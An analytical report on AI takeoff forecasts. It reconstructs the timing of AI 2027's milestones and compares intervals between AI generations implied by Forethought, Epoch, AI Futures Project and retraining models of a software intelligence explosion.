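Four years' worth of work takes 0.40 years, or 145 days, as the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The first year's worth of work takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18. The 15 percent chance that the step takes no time lowers the median to about four months, which agrees with the published figure of 0.3 years and the forecast date of July 2027.

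The formula also reproduces the published medians for the other two steps:

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Median calendar time | Time in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 1 month |

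The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes about 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best one, so total research effort has to grow by half. They define the next gap as twice as large, so effort has to grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. They use a similar method for the last step.

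Each step therefore needs about five times as much work as the one before, so the steps get shorter only if the multiplier grows more than fivefold. The multiplier at the start of the second step is five times that at the start of the first, and the two steps take about equally long. It then grows tenfold by the start of the last step, which takes about half as long. If the multiplier had kept growing fivefold at each milestone, from 5 to 25, 125 and 625, the formula would give between four and a half and five months for every step. Progress would still be extremely fast, but the intervals would not shrink.

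A lot depends on the tenfold increase from 25 to 250, and the evidence for it is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. Eight people answered the general version. For the ability to choose good experiments, the typical answer was a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10. This assumes that the advantage of better judgment keeps growing at the same rate far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it plausibly does, and use the same point to answer the Amdahl's law objection.

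The milestones are levels of ability, and a company can pass one without training or naming a new model. Agent-1 and Agent-2 come before the first milestone, which Agent-3 reaches in March 2027. The superhuman AI researcher follows in August, a month before the story introduces Agent-4. Agent-5 is the newest model at both remaining milestones. The gaps between milestones shrink steadily, from 5 months to 3 to 1, while the gaps between models are 13, 2, 6 and 2 months. Treating the milestones as model generations would therefore make some intervals too long and others too short.

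The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to train a model with the new methods. The multiplier covers waiting for experiments, but not, for example, a new three-month training run required to reach a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they have since added this delay to their newer model, making very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How the authors chose the dates

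The intervals between the Agents come largely from earlier drafting of the story, not from this calculation. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland began the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2027. By the time the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved later. The authors left the dates largely unchanged because shifting everything by a year or making the takeoff twice as slow would have taken a lot of rewriting, and they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

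The compute forecast influenced the story more directly than the takeoff forecast did. The authors made the compute forecast early and used its figures in the text. According to Lifland, the takeoff forecast, which came later, helped place the milestones relative to one another but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. This is why the story and the takeoff forecast sometimes disagree. The superhuman coder has a multiplier of 4 in the story and 5 in the forecast, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the story, four months before the forecast's median date.

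Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped it and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. That process can produce a plausible story, but it gives no particular reason to expect six months between Agent-3 and Agent-4 rather than three or nine. They thought the 2027 progression could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower.

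Lifland considers the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method, because it's hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Dividing them by a multiplier is sound in principle, since both describe research that starts with the same ideas still undiscovered. The group's earlier model of the time before the superhuman coder didn't compare research from the same starting point. It assumed that AI which doubles the speed of research also doubles progress compared with previous years, although the easier discoveries had already been made. That error made the superhuman coder arrive too early in the model.

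### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace in 2025, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 percent.

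Part of the shortfall arises because the starting estimate for early 2025 was too high, which made later estimates look like slow progress in comparison. The AI Futures Project explains that when it published the scenario, METR had not yet released its experiment in which developers worked more slowly with AI. AI companies' revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, according to a comment by one of the graders on the blog Second Thoughts. FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters, had contributed its own, slower estimates and found the story far-fetched. A year later, it thought that many specific predictions were uncomfortably close to reality.

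The most favorable comparison came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It calculates from METR's findings that AI alone had made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, and puts this speedup five months ahead of the scenario.

A simpler comparison gives a smaller lead. If software accounts for half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a software multiplier of 2.4. The scenario's multiplier passes that level in January 2027, when Agent-2 replaces Agent-1, so Anthropic would be two or three months ahead. By the same conversion, the ends of METR's wider range for the total speed-up, 1.3 and 3, correspond to multipliers of about 1.5 and 4, which the scenario reaches in early 2026 and March 2027. Anthropic could be anywhere from most of a year behind the scenario to four or five months ahead, so the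 evidence better supports the conclusion that it is roughly on schedule than any particular lead.

The scenario's sequence of models has matched reality less well. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends all of 2026 improving Agent-1 and introduces no new flagship. OpenAI seems to have introduced two new base models that year, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so real generations came faster than the scenario's, at least by the pre-training rule. Real generations also started from much smaller training runs. Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025, took 10^27 FLOP to train, about 15 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

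Real companies have also been closer in capability than the scenario assumes. OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 from the public because no rival is about to release a similar model. Lifland told AXRP that a tighter race would probably narrow the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 despite close competition, nine months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario.

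## Takeoff models and the intervals they imply

Takeoff models don't give dates for named AI models, as AI 2027 does, so the intervals between generations have to be calculated from a rate of progress. This report calculates the intervals below from the takeoff models' equations and published results. They were not published with the takeoff models.

### The simplest model

The simplest model rests on two assumptions. Software improves as a power of all the research done so far, and AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so better software means proportionally more research each day. If S is the level of software and R is cumulative research, then in suitable units

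S = R^r

dR/dt = S

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. At r = 1.25, doubling cumulative research makes software about 2.4 times as good (2^1.25).

R grows at the rate S / R, and S grows r times as fast as R. Since R equals S^(1/r),

growth rate of S = r × S / R = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and software improves faster as it gets better. If r is below 1, each improvement slows the next. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, as in the earlier example where each model doubled the speed of research but the next model needed twice as much research.

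Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r), so the pace itself doubles after r / (r − 1) doublings of software. When r is close to 1, a small change in r greatly changes the number of doublings required, which is 11 at r = 1.1, 5 at r = 1.25 and 2 at r = 2.

### From a growth rate to an interval

Suppose a generation is a tenfold gain in software, and the first one after full automation takes 4 months, about six times as fast as Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of threefold growth a year. Each later generation then takes 10^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

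| r | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 months | 7.1 months | 12.6 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.25 | 4 months | 2.5 months | 1.6 months | 1.0 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.3 months | 12 days | 4 days |

If each generation is a hundredfold improvement, the first two would take 6.5 and 2.6 months at r = 1.25. Bigger generations take longer, but their intervals also shrink more from one to the next.

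The intervals in the row for r = 1.25 add up to just under 11 months however many generations there are, so software would become infinitely good within a year. A realistic model needs a limit on how good software can get, and the point at which progress slows can matter as much as the starting value of r. The simple model also leaves out the time it takes to train each new system.

People use the term "intelligence explosion" for different rows of this table. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. One large jump in speed could meet this definition, even if generations then arrived at short but constant intervals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the growth rate has to keep rising as the technology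 improves, so intervals would have to keep shrinking.

### Two broader models

Davidson's full takeoff model, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covers the period before full automation, which the simple model skips. It calculates takeoff time as roughly distance divided by average speed. The distance is the gap in capability between AI that could readily do 20 percent of tasks and AI that could do all of them. If that gap were a factor of 10,000 in effective compute and AI crossed it in two years, a new generation with ten times the effective compute of the last would arrive every six months on average.

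Takeoff speed comes from growth equations for software and hardware. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that these equations replaced an earlier model's assumption that both improve at a steady rate. Research spending rises as human-level AI gets closer, which speeds up progress in both.

Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method. In *GATE review*, Greenblatt objected that even the 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median takeoff, and that it was unclear which parameters caused the difference. Neither model is a good source for intervals after full automation. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both continue past that point, but their authors don't claim they are meant to model it well.

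### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, focuses on that later period. It builds on a paper in which Eth and Davidson argued that such an explosion was plausible, and adds estimates of how fast and large it would be.

The forecast starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power then stays constant. Four parameters determine what happens next:

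| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought's median estimate of the initial speed-up is a factor of 8, which is lower than most of the evidence suggests. Five researchers cited by Forethought gave answers that imply a factor of 10 when asked about the total speed-up, and 28 when asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic model gives 15. Forethought chose the lower figure to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

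The parameter p makes more difference to the intervals than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. It measures how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labor doubles. In the simple model p is 1, so twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Forethought multiplies 0.6, for researchers who duplicate one another's work, by 0.5, for the share of progress that comes from labor and not from experiments. The result is 0.3, so doubling the labor raises the pace by only 23 percent. The number of software doublings needed to double the pace becomes

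r / (p × (r − 1))

At the median values this is 20 doublings, compared with 6 in the simple model with the same r. Forethought's model accelerates as much per doubling as the simple model does at r = 1.25 only at an r of 3, near the top of its range. The simple model's rapidly shrinking intervals are therefore an optimistic case, even for someone confident that r is above 1.

### How solid the estimate of r is

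The median of 1.2 is the end of a chain of adjustments, starting from Epoch AI's data on computer vision:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as in efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements in post-training | 4 |
| Remove growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
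| Allow for easy improvements running out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Researchers may have found many easy improvements only because growing clusters kept letting them work at new scales, which wouldn't happen with fixed hardware. To correct for this, Forethought used an OpenAI estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed capability level, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data.

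But the adjustments are much larger than the gap between the final estimate and 1. If post-training added nothing, the estimate would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start. Forethought also made an estimate that counted only improvements that make models cheaper to run, and got an r of roughly 1 to 2 before adjusting for fixed hardware and easy improvements running out. Its wide range for r gives about a 60 percent chance of acceleration, which seems fair given how indirect the evidence is.

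### Where software would run out

The forecast allows for a total gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. The first 2 to 6 of these would make AI as efficient at learning as a person. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, and the range of 2 to 6 reflects the uncertainty in both numbers.

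A further four to ten would come from learning better than people do. By Forethought's rough count, the brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, so it may have far too little data for its size. Machine learning experts also spend most of their lives on other things, and AI systems could share what they learn directly instead of putting it into words.

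These are guesses, and Forethought calls this parameter a massive uncertainty. The largest measured gain it found was in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, which rose by a factor of about 100 over three years. Erdil and Barnett, whom it cites as skeptics, doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold gain. If they are right, one tenfold generation would arrive very quickly, and progress would then slow.

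In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating once r drops below 1, long before software stops improving. At the median, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, after software has improved by a little under two orders of magnitude.

### The intervals this implies

A forecaster can draw thousands of combinations of the four parameters from these ranges and count how many produce a given amount of progress within a year. Forethought estimated about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would.

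A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, when software and computing power together increased effective compute about tenfold a year. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold gain, or three generations of tenfold each.

| Outcome | Probability | Average interval, tenfold generations | Average interval, hundredfold generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | – | 12 months | 24 months |
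| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | about 60% | 4 months or less | 8 months or less |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | about 40% | 6 weeks or less | 12 weeks or less |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | about 20% | 5 weeks or less | 10 weeks or less |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | about 10% | 12 days or less | 24 days or less |

The outcomes overlap, so the probabilities don't add up to 100 percent. If computing power also kept growing at its recent rate, it would add half a year of progress, and the 4-month interval would fall to about 3.4 months.

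Because an average can hide a change of direction, the next table shows the results of the model's equations with all four parameters at their medians. In Forethought's units, software has recently doubled every 3 months, and a tenfold gain in effective compute from software alone takes 8 doublings.

| Tenfold generation | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 2.3 months |
| 3 | 2.3 months |
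| 4 | 2.9 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months |
| 6 | 11 months |

Almost all of the change comes from the initial speed-up, which cuts the interval from 12 months to less than 3. The feedback loop then makes progress at most a third faster, and by the sixth generation the interval is almost as long as it was before automation. Judged by the first three generations alone, the new pace would look faster and nearly constant.

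Other plausible values give very different patterns. With r at 2.5 and p still at 0.3, the pace doubles after about five or six doublings of software, so the second tenfold generation would take less than half as long as the first, at least until r fell much. Forethought thinks that progress could run more than ten times as fast averaged over a year, but that 30 times as fast would take an extreme gain in efficiency or a new paradigm.

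The model's baseline may also start too late. In a variant where AI gradually speeds up research over the five years before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18 to 32 percent. The variant starts with more room for improvement and a higher r because the easy discoveries haven't been used up. It also fits later events better, since AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026.

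### When more researchers stop helping

The equations so far assume that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already millions of them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

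Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds a limit on how much research a company can usefully do at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the limit. What happens to the intervals depends on how quickly they do:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research, the usual model holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology itself improves, intervals keep shrinking, though less quickly.
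- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may shorten the intervals but they won't keep shrinking.

Under these assumptions, an r below 1 in past data still rules out an explosion, because it means that progress slows down. But an r above 1 doesn't establish that an explosion would happen, because it was measured when research teams were small, and a workforce hundreds of times larger might not get the same returns. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until someone runs this test, p is a weakness in Forethought's forecast, because its simulation uses one value of p throughout.

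The condition for acceleration also changes if labor is a poor substitute for computing power. Forethought assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly 1. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if the value is any lower, a fixed supply of chips eventually caps effective research, however many AI researchers there are. Progress would then explode only if it would also explode with a constant number of human researchers.

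Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better software lets the same chips do more research and also reduces the share of tasks that need a person. Research capacity eventually grows at the slower of the two rates these effects allow, so making AI researchers more efficient doesn't shorten intervals for long if they still can't do some essential part of the job.

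AI researchers can become better as well as more numerous. Trammell mentions that better research judgment could speed up progress without adding researchers, and the AI Futures Project makes such judgment central to its model.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025 to replace the separate calculations behind AI 2027. It simulates how fast software improves from the present to superintelligence, with computing power growing along the way. Research effort is the product of two quantities:

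research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is the ability to choose directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Experiment throughput is how many experiments the company can run, which depends on coding and computing power.

AI takes over coding first, and its share of coding tasks grows along an S-shaped curve as it improves. AI and human coders together determine how quickly the company can implement its experiments. Once coding is fast, limited computing power holds experiments back, so further improvements in coding help less and less.

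Research taste then becomes the main source of acceleration. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI systems replace the human researchers whose taste they surpass. But each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find. AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last.

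The December version's median settings fall short of this. Each time software efficiency doubles, taste improves by about 19 percent, but further progress becomes about 24 percent harder. Each doubling of research speed would therefore take 20 percent longer than the last. For tenfold gains in software, each interval would be about 17 percent longer than the previous one, so a first interval of 4 months would be followed by intervals of 4.7 and 5.5 months. This pace is close to constant, and it slows much less than in the simple model at r = 0.8.

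In 38 percent of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17 percent, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. That forecast used an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. The newer model projects a slower takeoff mainly because it assumes that AI's research taste improves more slowly, an assumption based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

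AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure than Forethought's, which converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. Using taste also avoids some of Trammell's objection, because one researcher with better judgment doesn't need to coordinate with a million others. But nobody has observed taste far above the human level, so the model relies on the assumption that the value of experiments keeps rising with taste beyond the best researchers at about the same rate as it does between average and good ones.

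### What it projects between milestones

The model's milestones are levels of ability, as in AI 2027, though some of the definitions have changed:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can do all of a company's coding without human coders |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also has research taste equal to the company's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one |
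| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The new definition of a superhuman AI researcher is easier to meet than the one in AI 2027. The AI has to do the work of the company's researchers as well as they would if they were all as good as the best one, but it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

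Some simulated takeoffs go from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in a few months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more chips. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the modeled chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence was 26 percent within a year and 43 percent within three years. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy. In the AI 2027 scenario, the same stretch from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months.

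These times, like those in AI 2027, are between milestones rather than between models, so the interval between models has to be derived from the growth of effective compute between the milestones.

In August 2026, the website began to show progress in ECI points by default, so readers can more easily find the intervals between generations by marking each 8-point gain on the projected curve. The model assumes that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds a fixed number of points. Progress starts at 15 points a year, so an 8-point generation takes 6.4 months. If effective compute grew five times as fast, the interval would be 1.3 months.

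That starting pace may already be too slow for the leading company, given METR's later findings about Anthropic.

### The 2026 changes to the model

The original model depended heavily on METR's time horizon, which it extrapolated to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized this dependence and noted that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, while its own alternative had 8. A detailed model can be more accurate, but it is easier to overfit and harder to understand.

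By August the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo's median estimates put uplift at 2 at the time, with the amount above 1 doubling every 5 months, and full automation at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Lifland and colleagues found it striking that all three methods gave similar dates, although all three relied on the forecasters' guesses about what full automation would look like.

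The training delay that the group added to the model slowed takeoff somewhat, but changes to the forecasters' estimates had the opposite effect. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's forecast takeoff slightly faster. In August, after seeing early results from an evaluation of AI research taste, Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's from 3.7 times to 4 times.

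A rough calculation puts the model close to the line between doublings that get longer and doublings that get shorter. If everything else stayed as it was in December, Lifland's two changes would make each doubling about 7 percent longer than the last, instead of 20 percent. With Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for the rate of improvement, each doubling would be about 10 percent shorter than the last, and intervals would keep shrinking through better taste alone.

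The third forecaster, Halstead, made adjustments outside the model that narrow the range from both ends. Halstead capped the length of many of the slowest takeoffs to account for AI speeding up chip production, which the model leaves out. Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of the simulations, in case real research has what AI Futures Project calls "unknown serial bottlenecks", unforeseen steps that have to happen one after another.

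## Whether retraining slows a software intelligence explosion

In the simplest takeoff models, better software speeds up research as soon as somebody discovers it, but a real company often has to train a new model first. In a Forethought research note from March 2025, published as rough work to invite discussion, Davidson concluded that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep accelerating AI progress by improving AI software, but wouldn't stop it. One calculation in the note puts the slowdown at about 20 percent, and another puts it at a factor of three. Davidson also thought that an explosion was unlikely to take less than ten months, unless training runs got shorter first or companies found large gains that need no retraining.

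### The argument for a 20 percent delay

The first calculation rests on four premises:

1. If better software took effect at once, it would have to double about five times before software progress became twice as fast. Davidson's range for this number, N, runs from 2 to more than 10.
2. Each generation takes two steps, one after the other. The company improves its software, then trains a new model.
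3. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company has to halve the time for both steps.
4. A company can use a doubling of training efficiency to save time. It trains an equally capable model with half the computation, so the same chips finish in half the time.

Five doublings of software therefore halve the research time, and a sixth halves the training time. The pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, which is 20 percent more.

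By this reasoning, retraining always adds one doubling to the N needed without it, so it matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If N is 10, the acceleration takes only 10 percent longer, but if N is 1, it takes twice as long. In either case, progress that would accelerate without retraining still accelerates with it.

Training runs would also stay fairly long. Cutting a 100-day run to about 3 days means halving it five times, which takes 30 doublings of software efficiency, a billionfold gain.

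### Why the delay could be longer

The count of six leaves out the research needed for the sixth doubling, which uses up ideas without making the AI researchers any better.

In the simple model from the previous section, N is 5 when the returns to software research, r, are 1.25. After five doublings without retraining, the AI researchers are 32 times as productive and cumulative research has grown 16-fold, so software progress is twice as fast. After six doublings with retraining, the researchers are still 32 times as productive, because the company used one doubling to shorten training runs. Cumulative research has grown 28-fold, so software progress is only about 1.15 times as fast.

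Doubling the speed of both steps requires software to double N × (1 + p) times, where p measures how much extra parallel labor speeds up research. In the simple model p is 1, so software has to double ten times and the delay is 100 percent. With Forethought's later median of 0.3 for p, the delay is 30 percent. Davidson's estimate of 20 percent is therefore probably too low, but the conclusion that progress would still accelerate holds.

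The next table applies these counts to successive generations. A generation here is a tenfold gain in effective compute from better software, and every row starts with the same rate of software improvement.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no retraining) | 4 months | 2.5 months | 1.6 months | 1.0 months |
| 6 (Davidson's count) | 4.8 months | 3.0 months | 1.9 months | 1.2 months |
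| 10 (with the extra research) | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 2.9 months | 2.3 months |

The extra research barely changes the first interval but almost doubles the fourth.

### The toy model

Davidson's second calculation simulates a company that has just used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all of the company's research. The company then uses half of the training chips to find better algorithms and the other half to train the model further. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

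With R for cumulative research, A for the efficiency of training algorithms and E for the total effective training behind the model, all starting at 1, the description amounts to three equations, with time in days:

A = R^r

dR/dt = E / 60

dE/dt = A / 200

A better-trained model does more research, which improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make each further day of training more effective. The 200 is the number of days that half the cluster, the share now used for training, would need to repeat the original training, which took the whole cluster 100 days.

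At r = 1.5, these equations closely match the figures in Davidson's table. Effective training is 1.6 times the original after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. The 200-day figure in the note's text is 100 times, which contradicts the table. Growth is slow at first because 60 days of training add little to a model that has already had 100 days on twice as many chips.

Davidson compared this model with a version in which every improvement takes effect immediately, and recorded how long each took to reach infinity. Real progress would hit some limit first, so these times are mainly useful for comparison.

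| N | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The note defines N above its first set of results as the number of times software has to double before the pace doubles, but above its second set as r, the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. Only the first definition fits, because the times in the table get longer as N rises, while a higher r would make the explosion faster. The rows correspond to an r of about 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3.

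The bottom row is fast because it has the lowest N and because its software starts out doubling every half month, compared with every 1.1 to 1.4 months in the other rows.

Solving the equations for N = 3 gives the intervals between tenfold gains in effective training, or in software efficiency when there is no retraining. The total times are about a month shorter than those in Davidson's spreadsheet, probably because the spreadsheet moves forward in steps.

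| Version | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 64 days | 30 days | 14 days | 6 days |
| Retraining, first run of 30 days | 100 days | 61 days | 39 days | 24 days |
| Retraining, first run of 100 days | 186 days | 99 days | 62 days | 39 days |

The intervals shrink in every version, but retraining makes them shrink less each time. If the first training run takes 100 days, the first tenfold gain takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and the fourth takes about six times as long.

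### Why the two calculations disagree

Davidson attributes the difference in results to how quickly each calculation assumes AI takes over research. In the first, AI takes over gradually and companies shorten their training runs as they go, so training is already short by the time software progress is ten times as fast. The toy model assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days.

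The results with a shorter first run support this explanation. When the first run lasts 30 days, retraining makes the explosion about twice as long instead of three times as long. But at N = 3 the first calculation gives a delay of only a third, and the extra research accounts for the remaining disagreement. The toy model includes that research, and its equations give a delay of exactly 100 percent when the first run lasts 24 days.

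The most important premise is therefore that companies shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Evidence from 2026 favors gradual automation, since AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic while people still made the main research decisions. Evidence about training runs is much scarcer because companies don't publish how long their current runs take.

A company would have a strong reason to shorten its training runs. A company whose software doubled every month should train for about six weeks, not 100 days, according to the formula for the best length of a training run.

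### Overlapping work, parallel training and starting from scratch

The first calculation treats research and training as separate steps, although Davidson notes that they overlap in practice. In early 2025 a frontier training run took about three months, and companies released frontier models one to two years apart. If research and training overlap completely, the longer one sets the interval between models. With nine months of research and three of training, training would start to limit the interval only once research was three times as fast. So with overlap, retraining would slow an explosion less at the start than later on.

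Premise 4 also requires that the same number of chips can work efficiently on a smaller training job. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates, a run of 10^29 FLOP on H100s with batches of 4 million tokens must take at least about 200 days to be efficient. Even the toy model's first run would need batches about twice that size, and a 30-day run would need batches of about 27 million tokens. Arcee has trained with batches of 134 million tokens, so batch size is probably not a barrier at first. It could become one later, because such large batches may not work for small training jobs.

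The toy model also favors fast progress by assuming that the company can keep improving one model with the latest algorithms, as if every discovery could be added to existing weights. Ege Erdil made a version in which the company has to train each new model from scratch. Davidson's note mentions this version without giving results, but a rough calculation with the same parameters suggests that the difference is large at first. If the company uses half its chips to train a new model, it gets the best result by day 200 if it does research for 96 days and then trains for 104. The new model would have 2.2 times as much effective training as the original, compared with 13 times under continuous retraining. Before about day 130, no new model could beat the original.

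Later on, starting over costs less, because the old training is worth little by the standards of much better algorithms.

### What happens if training can't get any shorter

Davidson's result depends on being able to keep shortening the cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the case where the cycle can only get so short. Ord uses "generation time" for the time from one improvement to the next one that builds on it.

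In a model with no delays, progress can reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that once each loop takes time, this can happen only if infinitely many loops fit into a finite period. If the first loop takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. But if every loop takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and because each adds a finite amount, progress by any given date stays finite.

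A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. Suppose a company trains a new model every month, and successive models increase effective compute by factors of 10, 100 and 10,000. The average doubling time falls from 9 days to 4.5 and then to just over 2.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed deployment delay between a discovery and the point when AI researchers benefit from it. The difficulty of new discoveries depends on everything found so far, including discoveries not yet deployed. The example uses values from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which imply an r of about 1.39. Without a delay, modelled software capability reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, going from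 a tenfold to a hundredfold total gain would take about 6.4 months, and the next two tenfold gains would take about 3.7 and 2.6 months. With a one-month delay, all of these intervals would be a third as long. Li and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model that includes the whole development cycle. The length of the cycle doesn't affect whether improvements amplify themselves, but it limits how fast they can do so. If each improvement produces 1.5 times as much improvement in the next cycle and a cycle takes three months, the effect takes at least about five months to double, however much research the company does. Shortening the cycle to one month lowers the minimum doubling time to 1.7 months.

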